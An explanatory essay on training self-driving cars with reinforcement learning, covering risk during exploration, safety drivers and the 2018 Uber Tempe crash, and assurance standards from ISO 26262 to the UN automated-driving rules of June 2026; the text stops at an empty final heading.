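# Reinforcement learning for driving: risk during training and the safety assurance of the deployed vehicle

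## Background: how a driving agent learns, and what vehicle safety means

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. A program acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and changes its behaviour to score higher later. The method has produced superhuman players of Go and chess, and engineers have also tried it on cars. Vehicle safety engineers gather evidence, before a car goes into service, that it will not expose people to unreasonable danger. Anyone who wants to put a car trained by reinforcement learning on a public road needs the vocabulary of both fields.

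### A car learns to keep its lane

In *Learning to Drive in a Day*, Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018) taught a two-seat electric car to follow a lane on 250 metres of private road, starting from a neural network with random settings. The experiment is old and small, which makes it a good example because all the parts of the method are easy to see.

The agent is the program that learns, and its environment is everything else, including the mechanics of the car. At each time step the agent receives a state, which describes the current situation. For this car, the state was one camera image plus the speed and the steering angle. A camera image is strictly an observation, because it can miss part of the true state, such as a child hidden behind a parked van, but driving papers often use "state" for both. The agent then picks an action, here a steering angle and a target speed, using a rule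 called its policy. After each action it receives a number called the reward, for which Kendall and colleagues used forward speed. An episode is one run from a starting point to a stop. In their work, an episode ended when the safety driver, a trained person in the car, took over, or when the speed passed 10 km/h. The driver then put the car back in the middle of the lane for the next episode.

A single reward is a poor guide, because a steering error often shows its cost only a second or two later. The agent therefore works with the return, which adds up the rewards from now to the end of the episode and counts later ones for less:

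G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the present step, r₁ the reward for the next, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. Kendall and colleagues set it to 0.9. Since chance plays a part on any road, the same policy earns different returns on different runs, and what training tries to raise is the average, the expected return:

V(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | start in state s, follow policy π ]

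E is the average over all random outcomes, and π is the policy. The value function V gives the average return from following the policy, starting in a given state.

Suppose every step in the lane earns a reward of 1 and γ is 0.9. A car that never leaves the lane has a return of 10. A car that is already drifting, so that the driver will take over after five steps, has a return of about 4.1. That difference is the only signal that drifting is bad. At a takeover, Kendall and colleagues' agent lost only the reward it could no longer earn, and for a given state that loss was the same whether the car was about to touch the verge or a person.

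Averages also hide rare events. A policy that earns 10 on 999 runs and nothing on the thousandth has an expected return of 9.99, whatever happened on the run that earned nothing. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) point out in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* that maximising expected return does not by itself account for the safety of the decisions along the way or the risks of exploring.

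The discount factor also matters for safety. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) gives a rule of thumb under which a factor of 0.95, with steps of a tenth of a second, corresponds to looking about two seconds ahead. Two seconds is uncomfortably short for a car at motorway speed, and a penalty for a collision five seconds away would count for only about 8 percent of its full size.

The learning itself runs on two networks in Kendall and colleagues' design. One is the policy. The other, the critic, estimates Q(s, a), the expected return if the car takes action a in state s and follows the policy from then on. After every step the car stores a record of the state, the action, the reward and the next state, s′. Training draws batches of 64 such records and adjusts the critic until the two sides of this relation roughly agree:

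Q(s, a) ≈ r + γQ(s′, π(s′))

If the episode ended at that step, the last term is omitted. Training also adjusts the policy towards actions that the critic rates higher. Between episodes, the computer made 250 of these adjustments in about 25 seconds while the driver repositioned the car.

The critic has no evidence about actions that the car never took. The agent therefore has to explore, which means trying actions that the current policy does not rate best in order to learn their consequences. The simplest method is to pick a random action some fixed share of the time. Kendall and colleagues instead added a drifting random disturbance to the steering and speed commands. They had to tune it because gentle noise was easier for the safety driver to anticipate, while wilder noise covered more situations. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) classes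 reinforcement learning as "active acquisition" because the learner's own actions determine which data it gets. To learn what happens near the edge of the lane, a car has to drive there or get the information from somewhere else.

On-policy methods learn only from actions chosen by the current policy, so each change to the policy requires new driving. Off-policy methods can also learn from actions chosen by another policy, such as a human driver or an older version of the agent. Kendall and colleagues used an off-policy method. Their car drove with noise added to its actions during training, but they switched the noise off for test runs. People near the car during training were therefore exposed to slightly different behaviour from that of the trained policy.

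After 11 training episodes and about 15 minutes, the best version drove the 250 metres without a takeover. A car that drove straight ahead at constant speed needed 11 takeovers on the same road.

### Copying human drivers, and what trial adds

Imitation learning needs no reward and, in its simplest form, no trial and error. Developers record good human drivers and train the network to choose what the human chose in the same situation. Good drivers seldom drift towards the kerb, so the recordings contain few examples of recovering from it. After one small error, a policy trained this way can end up in a situation for which it has no example, make a larger error there, and get steadily further from anything a human demonstrated.

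Developers want reinforcement learning mainly because the agent experiences the consequences of its own mistakes and the reward penalises them. Kendall and colleagues describe it as a "corrective mechanism" for learned driving. In *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022), Lu, Fu and colleagues at Waymo, Google and Berkeley provide evidence that it corrects real mistakes. They trained policies on recordings of more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco and added a simple reward that fell whenever the car came within a metre of another vehicle or the road edge. On the hardest test scenarios, policies trained with both imitation and reinforcement learning collided or left the road over 38 percent less often than those trained with imitation alone.

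The mixture also did better than reinforcement learning without the human recordings, which produced cars that swerved and accelerated abruptly. Lu and colleagues ran these tests in simulation, where the other road users replayed their recorded movements whatever the car did. The results are therefore decent evidence that a reward helps where copying human drivers falls short, but much weaker evidence about how such a car would drive among people who react to it.

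### The vocabulary of vehicle safety

Safety engineers define harm as injury to people or damage to their health, to property or to the environment, and a hazard as a source of possible harm. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) uses a pedestrian to illustrate how a hazard leads to harm. A collision with a pedestrian is always possible in traffic, but this hazard stays latent until a car behaves dangerously near a pedestrian, for instance by failing to slow down properly. The resulting hazardous event leads to harm only if nobody brings it under control.

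Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. According to Nolte and colleagues, the probability depends on how often the dangerous behaviour occurs, how long the vehicle operates where it could hurt someone, and how likely it is that someone can still control the event. With random steering, the lane-keeping car often behaved dangerously, travelling only about 7 metres between takeovers. Yet the risk was fairly low because the road was private, the speed was at most 10 km/h or so, and the driver could cut off the automation by touching the brake or the wheel.

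Safety here means freedom from unreasonable risk. Any moving car carries some risk, and Nolte and colleagues warn that rules written with absolute safety in mind could keep the technology off the road altogether. Regulators therefore need a standard for what counts as unreasonable. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), as first published, risk is unreasonable when occupants and other road users face more of it overall than they would with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. A UN draft of January 2026 would require at least the level of "a competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. Read literally, the UN wording is stricter, because actual manual driving includes tired and drunk drivers.

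The EU text also separates danger caused by a malfunction, such as a failed steering motor, from danger in a system with no fault, such as a camera system that misses a pedestrian in low sun. Much of what can go wrong with a learned policy resembles the missed pedestrian. The computer runs the network correctly but the network's output is wrong, so checking for broken parts does not reveal the problem.

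An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the entire driving task: steering, controlling speed, watching the road and responding to what happens on it. It operates within an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions its makers designed it for. For a slow shuttle, the domain might be one loop of a university campus, in daylight and without snow. Every safety claim about the shuttle applies only to those conditions. Evidence from a dry country lane gives very little support to a claim about a motorway in the rain.

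Verification checks whether a system meets its written requirements, while validation checks whether the system, including those requirements, is right for how people will use it. Suppose a car is required to stay within 20 centimetres of the lane centre. Engineers measure its position over many runs, find that it does, and the car passes verification. It then brushes a cyclist at the edge of the lane because the requirements didn't include moving over for cyclists. Validation is meant to catch such omissions. The distinction matters for reinforcement learning because a reward is also a kind of written requirement, and an agent can satisfy it fully and still drive unsafely.

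A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For the campus shuttle, the top claim might be that pedestrians on the loop face no unreasonable risk. That claim would rest on narrower ones about detecting people, braking in time and stopping safely when a sensor fails, each with its own test results. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a summary by the law firm Sidley, explains that the UN draft relies on this approach rather than a single pass mark.

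### Whose risk: training and service

Learning risk is the risk of harm from the agent's behaviour while it trains. It affects anyone nearby, including the safety driver, the staff beside the track and, if the training takes place on a public road, people who never agreed to take part. Operational risk is the risk of harm from the released system in service. It affects the system's passengers and everyone who walks, cycles or drives where the system operates.

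Either the learning risk or the operational risk can be high while the other is low. Imagine a company that trains a full-size lorry from random settings on a test track, at speed, with staff close by. The lorry swerves and brakes without reason for weeks, so the learning risk is high. The company then switches exploration off, tests the final policy at length, and releases it only to move trailers at walking pace inside a fenced yard that people cannot enter while the lorry is moving. The operational risk is low, and the erratic driving during training does not raise it.

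Conversely, a lane-keeping policy can learn entirely in a simulator, where a crash uses some computing time but puts nobody at risk. If its developers then put it on city streets, among cyclists and wet leaves that the simulator never contained, the operational risk is high, and the fact that training harmed nobody is no evidence against that.

The small electric car is closer to this second pattern. Training on a private road at low speed kept the risk down, but the best result was a drive of 250 metres without a takeover. Even if takeovers were equally likely at every metre of road, a run of that length without one would be compatible, at the 95 percent confidence level, with a true rate as high as one takeover every 83 metres. Nobody proposed to release that car, but its result shows how little a quick and careful training run can establish about performance in service.

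The risk during training can be separated from the risk after deployment only if the car stops learning before it enters service. If it keeps exploring with passengers on board, they are exposed to both risks at once.

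## How learning by trial puts the car and the people around it at risk

Learning by trial can hurt people for several reasons, and a precaution against one often does nothing about the others. For instance, a car that starts with a better policy still has to explore, and exploring less doesn't help with a hazard the car has never encountered.

### Where the danger comes from

The most visible danger is a policy that cannot drive yet. A neural network with random settings steers at random, and a person has to take over every few metres. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Learning to Mastery*, let a vehicle learn from random settings on the campus roads of Tianjin University. They describe its first 10,000 steps, about 17 minutes of driving, as highly random, with frequent takeovers by the human supervisor. Developers can skip much of this phase by starting with a policy trained to imitate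 human drivers, though imitation introduces its own mistakes.

Exploration means deliberately adding errors to the car's driving. Even a policy that keeps its lane well will wander when exploration noise disturbs the steering. People near the car during training therefore usually face worse driving than the current policy is capable of.

Some driving errors cannbe corrected once they are made. A car that drifts over a lane line at walking pace can steer back, but one that enters a wet bend too fast may leave the road because no steering or braking available to it is strong enough. This makes learning difficult, since the mistake comes a few seconds before the damage and the car can look fine in between.

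A learner without prior knowledge also discovers a hazard only by meeting it. If the reward is forward speed, the agent has no reason to slow down for a child at the kerb until a takeover or a collision has cut an episode short. If a hazard turns up on average once in 10,000 kilometres, a car that has driven 5,000 has about a 60 percent chance of never having met it. The campus vehicle is a mild example. After 40,000 steps it could drive straight, if unsteadily, and takeovers had become less frequent. At around 50,000 steps, after more than an hour of practice, the training added pedestrians, cyclists and other vehicles, and takeovers rose sharply again until the policy adapted.

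Finally, training can make a competent policy worse. An update that improves one manoeuvre can spoil another, because the same network produces both. The critic can also overestimate the value of an action on which it has little data, and the policy then moves towards that action. *Beyond Safe Execution* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares several learners in a simulator, including a stripped-down one with this weakness. A policy that had only copied demonstrations completed 70 percent of its test runs safely. After a million steps of further learning, the stripped-down learner completed 42 percent safely. When a safety filter was switched on, it had to correct 37 percent of the stripped-down learner's actions, compared with 3 percent of the copied policy's. The better-designed learners all improved on the copied policy, so decline is avoidable. But a safety driver who has learned what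 the car does well may be wrong about it after the next update.

### The safe-exploration problem

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) discusses these dangers in general terms as the problem of safe exploration. An agent needs to explore the actions whose consequences it understands least. In a video game the worst outcome is a lost life or a lower score, but in the physical world a bad action can destroy the agent or trap it in a state it cannot leave. The problem is to let the agent learn what it needs to without causing unacceptable outcomes.

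Common exploration rules make no attempt to avoid dangerous actions. Some occasionally pick an action at random, and others treat every untried action as promising until experience shows otherwise. Amodei and colleagues add that more sophisticated exploration could be even more dangerous, because a bad plan followed consistently can do more harm than random errors. On a road, a random steering movement is often over before the car has left its lane, whereas an agent that spends a minute testing how closely it can follow a lorry has much more time to cause a crash.

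They also argue that avoiding the worst outcomes often takes very little knowledge. Someone who wants to learn about tigers can buy a tiger or a book about tigers, and needs to know almost nothing about tigers to see that the book is safer. Developers often program this kind of knowledge as a fixed rule, such as making a robot helicopter climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. That works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them. This is nearly true of driving at walking pace in an empty lane, but not of driving on a city street.

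Amodei and colleagues list several remedies, including learning from demonstrations, exploring in simulation and changing the objective so that rare disasters weigh more. Another, bounded exploration, best fits early experiments with real cars. It lets the agent take any action inside a region where even the worst action does limited or reversible harm. A quadcopter high above the ground has time to recover from a fall, and a car moving slowly on a private road has a similar margin. But a region small enough to be harmless contains few of the situations that the car will have to handle later.

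A person could also review risky actions before the agent takes them. Amodei and colleagues expected the agent to explore too often for anyone to check, or too fast for anyone to judge. A car that chooses a new action ten times a second makes 36,000 choices an hour. Safety drivers therefore watch what the car does and step in when something looks wrong, which leaves them less time to prevent harm than if they reviewed each action beforehand.

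Crashes during exploration also don't fit the usual idea of an accident well. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) quotes the 2016 definition, in which a system "designed and deployed" for some task produces harmful and unexpected results. A car exploring on a road has not been deployed yet, and its developers know that it will make mistakes. They may not know when it will crash, but they have chosen where it trains, how fast it goes and who is nearby.

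### Adding up the harm

Harm to the car, to the safety driver and to other people should be considered separately. A dented wing costs the developer money, and the developer can reasonably decide that what the car learns is worth the expense. The safety driver risks injury, but has training, a seat belt and a brake pedal. A cyclist on the same road has none of these and probably doesn't know that the car is learning. Experimenters nevertheless often penalise all collisions equally. In the simulator tests of Li and colleagues (2025), the reward fell by 5 points whether the car hit a vehicle, a human or an object.

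Training produces a series of policies, π₁, π₂ and so on up to the final one, π_K. Write b₁, b₂, … b_K for the same policies as they actually drive during training, with the exploration noise included. Let n be the distance driven with each and h the expected harm per kilometre. The expected harm over the whole of training is

H = n₁h(b₁) + n₂h(b₂) + … + n_K h(b_K)

A test of the finished policy estimates only h(π_K), the harm rate at the end of training with the noise switched off. There is one such sum each for damage to the car, injuries to safety drivers and injuries to everyone else.

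Take two invented learners that each drive 1,000 kilometres. Learner A starts from random settings and learner B from a copy of human driving.

| Part of training | Distance | Learner A, collisions per km | Learner B, collisions per km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 100 km | 1 | 0.05 |
| Middle | 400 km | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Late | 500 km | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Expected collisions in total | 1,000 km | 145 | 18 |

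Both learners finish training with a rate of one collision per 100 kilometres, and testing their final policies could not reveal a difference between them. But learner A had eight times as many collisions during training as the other.

The gap can be much larger than that. In Li and colleagues' 2025 simulator tests, a standard learner without human help had about 7,440 collisions with traffic or obstacles over a million training steps. Their own method, which let a human take over at any time, had 32 over 50,000 steps. In the final tests, the standard learner's policy averaged 0.47 crashes per run and reached the destination in 77 percent of runs, compared with 0.31 crashes and 83 percent for their method. The finished policies differed modestly, but the standard learner had about 230 times as many collisions in training, because its training was 20 times as long and had about 12 times as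 many collisions per step.

Another method that let a human take over had a training cost of only 49 in the same tests, but its final policy crashed four times per run.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving*, a 2026 simulator study, reports the share of training episodes without a collision. This figure is useful, but it doesn't account for the length of training. A learner that avoids collisions in 99 percent of its episodes will still have crashed in about 100 of them after 10,000 attempts.

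### Fifteen minutes on a private road

Kendall and colleagues' lane-keeping experiment of 2018 makes it possible to put real numbers on the training of a real car. Their two-network method was deep deterministic policy gradients (DDPG). A DDPG policy gives exactly one action for each state, so without some added disturbance it would never try anything else. They used Ornstein-Uhlenbeck noise, which has a short memory:

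xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + θ(μ − xₜ) + σεₜ

xₜ is the disturbance added to the action at step t, μ is the level it tends to return to, and θ sets how strongly it returns. εₜ is a new random number drawn from a normal distribution at each step, and σ scales that number. In their simulator, the best values were 0.6 for θ and 0.4 for σ. With these values, if μ is zero, 40 percent of each disturbance carries over to the next step, and the disturbance has a standard deviation of about 0.44. The steering command ran from −1 to 1, so noise of that size often amounts to almost half of full steering to one side. For the real car, they adjusted the noise until the vehicle behaved much as it had in the simulator.

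Kendall and colleagues describe tuning this noise as a trade-off with the safety driver's comfort, but that understates the risk. A driver who cannot tell a harmless wobble from the start of a real departure must either take over early, which loses data, or wait, which risks a crash. The noise probably didn't fade much during training. Its half-life in the simulator was 250 episodes, and at that rate it would have lost about 3 percent of its strength after 11 episodes.

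The vehicle was a 500-kilogram Renault Twizy. The reward was forward speed, so the total reward for an episode gives the distance driven before the takeover, apart from the discounting. One version was trained on raw camera pixels. The other used a second network to compress each image into a short list of numbers, and that network learned to do this from five episodes of purely random driving.

| Input to the policy | Training episodes | Training distance | Training time | Metres per training episode | Takeovers in the best test |
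|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 35 | 298.8 m | 37 min | 8.5 | 1 |
| Compressed image | 11 | 195.5 m | 15 min | 17.8 | 0 |

A car that drove straight ahead on the same road went 22.7 metres between takeovers, farther than even the more successful learner averaged during training. That learner drove 195.5 metres in total during training, less than the length of the 250-metre road, so it cannot have reached the end in any training episode. A car covers 195.5 metres in about 70 seconds at 10 km/h, the speed at which an episode was cut off. The people at the site were therefore exposed to very bad driving, but perhaps for only a few of those 15 minutes.

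Other drivers sometimes wanted to use the private road. When they did, the safety driver ended the episode and triggered a task called "undo", which restored the network to its state before the episode began. Otherwise, training would have treated the interruption as a result of the agent's bad driving. Undo affected only the network, so the safety driver still had to protect the other drivers.

When Kendall and colleagues first tuned the method in a simulator, ending episodes early led to a better policy. A safety driver who takes over in good time may therefore help the agent learn, as well as protecting the car and the people around it.

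### How far a safety driver can be trusted

Low speed provided much of the protection in that experiment. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 0.9 times the acceleration of gravity can stop a car travelling at 10 km/h in less than 5 metres. At 72 km/h (45 mph), stopping takes about 53 metres, and each kilogram of the car carries 52 times as much kinetic energy before braking. The near-empty road also reduced the risk, because there was nobody nearby to hit when most mistakes happened. At higher speed on a busy road, the driver would have to prevent nearly all of the harm alone.

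The driver's job also changes as the agent improves. At 17.8 metres per episode and 10 km/h, the driver takes over every six or seven seconds and so stays attentive. For mature automated vehicles in the United States, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DRARL*, cite an average of 47,000 kilometres per disengagement, which is when the automation gives up control or a person takes it. At 50 km/h that is 940 hours of driving, or more than a hundred eight-hour shifts. Takeovers this rare give the driver very little practice, and Kendall and colleagues had already pointed out that rarer takeovers give the agent a weaker training signal.

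On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The crash is evidence about relying on a person to catch the automation's errors. It is not evidence about exploration noise, because the car was not a reinforcement learning agent exploring the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigated the crash, describes it in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

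The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and each time it discarded the record of her movement. It identified an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. By design, it then waited one second before acting, partly to let the operator take control. The operator was looking down. A television programme had been streaming on her phone for the whole trip, and she had looked towards the bottom of the centre console for 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads. The operator began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the woman and start to respond.

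The operator's work record was unremarkable. She had completed Uber's three-week training, had never received a reprimand and had covered the route 73 times in automated mode. Uber's test cars had travelled that route about 50,000 times by the night of the crash. The NTSB attributes her distraction to automation complacency, which researchers have found in settings from air traffic control to industrial monitoring. People are worse at detecting failures when a system rarely fails, so better automation tends to make supervisors less watchful.

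Uber had also weakened the other protections. About five months earlier, it had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. Its supervisors rarely reviewed video from the cameras inside the cars. It had set the Volvo's own emergency braking to be off whenever Uber's automation was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. When Volvo simulated the crash with its braking active, the car avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and hit her at under 10 miles per hour in the other three. The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and poor oversight of its operators among the contributing factors.

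The rate at which dangerous errors get past a safety driver is roughly the rate at which the car makes them multiplied by the share the driver misses. Suppose, using invented figures, that the policy makes one dangerous error per kilometre and an alert driver misses 1 percent of them. One error per 100 kilometres then gets through. If training reduces dangerous errors to one per 10 kilometres but the driver relaxes and misses 10 percent, the result is still one per 100 kilometres. Nobody has measured how the share missed changes as a car in training improves, but an increase would agree with what the NTSB found. This suggests that the risky period may come late in training, when the car drives well nearly all the time but the agent is still exploring and each update can still change what it does.

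### Takeovers as lessons

The campus experiment of 2025 is the closest recent counterpart to the Twizy experiment, and it was bolder, because random pedestrians, bicycles and vehicles shared the training route. The agent made 100,000 decisions at ten per second. By 80,000 steps it could complete the route without help, and it later drove a second route that it had not trained on. For protection, Li and colleagues (2025) describe a human operator who could take control with a switch, the steering wheel or the pedals. They call the vehicle an unmanned ground vehicle but don't give its weight or speed, so its risk can't be compared with the Twizy's.

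Their agent received no reward in the usual sense. When the human took over, training pushed the value of the human's action towards +1 and the value of the action that the agent had wanted to take towards −1. For the driving in between, the method passed these values backwards in time. Apart from a term that encourages varied actions, it used the ordinary learning relation with the reward left out:

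Q(s, a) ≈ γQ(s′, a′)

Here a′ is the action the policy chooses in the next state. A situation that tends to lead to a takeover two seconds later therefore also gets a low value, even though nobody intervened in it.

When a human took over, Kendall and colleagues' agent learned only that the episode had ended. The campus agent also learned which action the human preferred, which helps explain why it needed so little driving. This method takes human effort, however. In the simulator version of the experiment, the human supplied 14,800 of the 50,000 training steps, about 30%.

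Li and colleagues (2026) took more precautions in their later experiment with an uncrewed ground vehicle. They started with a policy that could already drive, learned from 24 human demonstrations. They checked every action against a model of the vehicle's motion before the vehicle carried it out, and trained on a controlled course with set layouts of obstacles. They then froze the policy and tested it on a bend with two obstacles that it had never practised, where it succeeded in 95 percent of trials.

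Using a small vehicle can also protect people. *Drive Fast, Learn Faster* (2025) describes a one-tenth scale race car that learned entirely on the physical track, reached more than 6.5 metres per second and improved on a strong conventional controller's lap time by up to 11.5 percent. A safety filter steered the car back to a known path when an action looked unsafe. A car that small has around a thousandth of the volume of a full-size one, so a bad crash mostly just breaks parts. The result supports the claim that an agent can learn fast driving on real hardware, but it gives little guidance on whether a full-size car should be allowed to learn the same way.

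Companies with vehicles already on the road can collect recordings of driver takeovers without any exploration. The car drives with a fixed policy, its driver intervenes when necessary, and the learning happens later on a computer. Zhou and colleagues studied 2,843 disengagements from automated vehicles being tested in Beijing and Guangzhou. They found the raw recordings hard to learn from because the mistake may have come earlier than the takeover, each case tends to occur only once, and some drivers take over when nothing is wrong.

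The method looks for another road user whose behaviour the agent had seldom met in training. If it finds one, it rebuilds the scene in a simulator, where the agent practises it with variations. If it finds none, it treats the takeover as casual and drops the case. This filter is sensible for a cyclist who shoots across a junction, but it could also discard real faults, because a policy can make a mistake in ordinary traffic when no other road user is behaving unusually.

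Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving While Deployed*, worked with 11,162 takeovers from production vehicles in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. A model that copies what happened around a takeover learns to react as late as the human did, so they created alternative paths by shifting the human's correction earlier in half-second steps and by varying the car's own plans. A second network, trained on the takeover records, scored these candidates, and the best one replaced the recorded path only if it scored clearly higher. This is supervised rather than reinforcement learning, because the driving model copies the improved paths and never tries actions out for a reward.

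In simulated scenes reconstructed from real driving, the retrained model succeeded in 81.6 percent of cases, compared with 70.9 percent for the model in service and 75.3 percent for direct copying. No car had to explore on a public road. But the training data still came from cars in ordinary city traffic, and it included a mistake only if the driver noticed it and took over.

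## What vehicle assurance requires, and where learning by trial conflicts with it

A car manufacturer has to argue that a vehicle is safe before anyone buys it, when most of the evidence about it doesn't exist yet. Several industry standards describe how to build that argument. They cover different causes of harm, so the maker of an automated car normally needs to use several of them together. In June 2026, a UN forum added international rules.

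### Faults, and how much care each one deserves

ISO 26262 is the car industry's main standard for functional safety, which means freedom from unreasonable risk caused by malfunctions in electrical and electronic systems. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published it in 2011 and revised it in 2018. Engineers who follow it begin by defining the system under assessment, called the item, including its functions, boundaries and connections to the rest of the car. They then list how the item could malfunction and the driving situations in which each malfunction would be dangerous.

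They give each combination three ratings. Severity runs from S0 for no injuries to S3 for injuries that are probably or possibly fatal. Exposure, from E0 to E4, describes how often a car is in the situation. E2 means less than 1 percent of its operating time, and E4 means more than 10 percent. Controllability, from C0 to C3, describes how likely people are to avoid the harm once the malfunction has begun. C3 means that fewer than 90 percent of drivers would avoid it.

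Together the ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL). The standard provides a lookup table, but as long as no rating is zero, adding up the three numbers gives the same result:

| Severity + exposure + controllability | Level |
|---|---|
| 10 | ASIL D |
| 9 | ASIL C |
| 8 | ASIL B |
| 7 | ASIL A |
| 6 or less | Ordinary quality management |

If a fault turned the steering sharply at motorway speed, engineers would probably rate it S3, E4 and C3, which add up to 10 and give ASIL D. On a slow shuttle with an attendant beside a stop button, they might rate the same fault S2, E4 and C1, which gives ASIL A. With no driver or attendant on board, they would struggle to justify a controllability rating better than C3.

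A higher level requires stricter development. At ASIL D, the target for dangerous random hardware failures is fewer than one in 100 million hours of operation. The standard has no such target for software, because a program doesn't wear out. Instead, it relies on disciplined specification, design, review and testing to keep mistakes out.

### Harm from a car with nothing wrong with it

A car can also hurt someone when every part works as designed. ISO 21448, published in 2022, addresses this risk as "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF. It covers gaps in the specification, limits of sensors and algorithms, and foreseeable misuse. After the 2018 crash in Tempe, for example, the NTSB found that Uber's design made no allowance for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, so the software could fail to handle one without any component breaking.

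ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether the manufacturer knows about them and whether the car is hazardous in them. That gives four areas:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A pedestrian on a crossing in daylight, whom the car detects reliably | A pedestrian in low sun, whom the camera sometimes misses |
| Unknown | An odd situation that nobody has considered but the car handles | An odd situation that nobody has considered and the car gets wrong |

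Manufacturers can shrink the known hazardous area by improving the sensors, changing the software or excluding low sun from the operational design domain. They have to search for unknown hazardous scenarios through analysis, simulation, track tests and driving in traffic until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. Because nobody can count the scenarios that remain undiscovered, this argument has to rest on indirect evidence, such as how rarely further driving reveals a new problem.

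ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adapts both standards to artificial intelligence in road vehicles. A PAS, or "publicly available specification", is a document that ISO can issue faster than a full standard. ISO/PAS 8800 covers cases in which a trained model gives a wrong or inadequate output, whether or not the hardware has failed. Developers must derive the model's safety requirements from the vehicle's, manage the data used to train and test the model, and argue from evidence that the remaining errors are tolerable. They must also plan how to keep that argument valid once the vehicle is in service.

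UL 4600, first published in 2020 by the American standards organisation UL, covers vehicles that drive without human supervision and centres on the safety case. It lists many hazards and common mistakes, and for each one the developer must show how the safety case deals with it or explain why it doesn't apply. An independent assessor then reviews the whole case. The standard doesn't prescribe a design or a pass mark, so a developer can use almost any technology, including reinforcement learning, but has to defend the choice.

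### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted two instruments on automated driving that share their technical requirements. UN Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 treaty under which authorities approve vehicle types and recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 belongs to a 1998 treaty that includes the United States and China. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a GTR is a non-binding template, and each country decides whether and how to adopt it. The session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records a consensus vote for the GTR that included the United States, China, the European Union, Japan and the United Kingdom, with three countries abstaining.

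Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, starts a six-month period for objections, after which the regulation takes effect unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members object. This matches the date of January 2027 in The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026), but not the wait of roughly one month given in UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*.

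The rules apply to systems that perform the whole driving task within a stated domain, including those that may hand control back to a person. Their requirements for the driving itself are broad. Sidley quotes one from the January 2026 draft of the GTR, which has no numerical threshold: "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision". According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), Japan's representative told the forum that the drafts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria.

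A safety management system is a company's procedures for finding, assessing and reducing risks, from early development until the vehicles leave service. Internal and external auditors check it periodically. The manufacturer also submits a safety case for the driving system, with a detailed description of the operational design domain that covers road types, speed limits, weather, lighting and other traffic. After release, the manufacturer must monitor the vehicles and investigate and report dangerous events. Every vehicle carries a recorder for safety-related data.

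The evidence has to come from simulation, track tests and real roads. Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation*, explains that no single method is sufficient and that the system has to respond properly to normal, critical and failure scenarios. An approval authority can ask for demonstrations or further tests if it doubts the manufacturer's evidence. The authority also has to judge whether a simulator is credible, which is difficult and matters even more when the policy was trained in one.

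The overall benchmark is a competent and careful human driver. Proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would have manufacturers explain how they determine and apply that benchmark, without presuming any one approach to be better. This leaves room for unusual technology, but two manufacturers could then satisfy the same rule with different ideas of a careful driver. A British paper of October 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), identifies other problems in Regulation No. 185, where some requirements have no matching assessment provision and vice versa.

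### An item that won't hold still

Safety assessment under ISO 26262 covers a defined item. When engineers change the item, they have to analyse the effects and repeat any safety work the change has invalidated. This is manageable for steering software with a few releases a year, but Kendall and colleagues' agent adjusted its networks about 2,500 times in a quarter of an hour.

The effects of a training update are also hard to trace. When a programmer changes a braking threshold, colleagues can work out which functions use it. A training update shifts many parameters slightly, and the same parameters affect everything the policy does, including steering on bends and on straights. Engineers can measure how the updated policy behaves in the situations they test, but they have no list of the situations in which its behaviour changed.

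A developer could try defining the item as the learning process instead of the policy. The learning algorithm, the speed limit, the test area and the driver's controls stay the same from episode to episode, so there is something fixed to assess. But the safety claim has to hold for every policy the process might produce, including the random one at the start. At 10 km/h on a private road, with a driver's foot near the brake, that claim is plausible because it barely depends on the policy. On a city street, the claim would need some other protection that works however badly the policy behaves. Separate safety layers are meant to provide it, and much of the case for letting a real car learn depends on how well they work.

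### Exposure before knowledge

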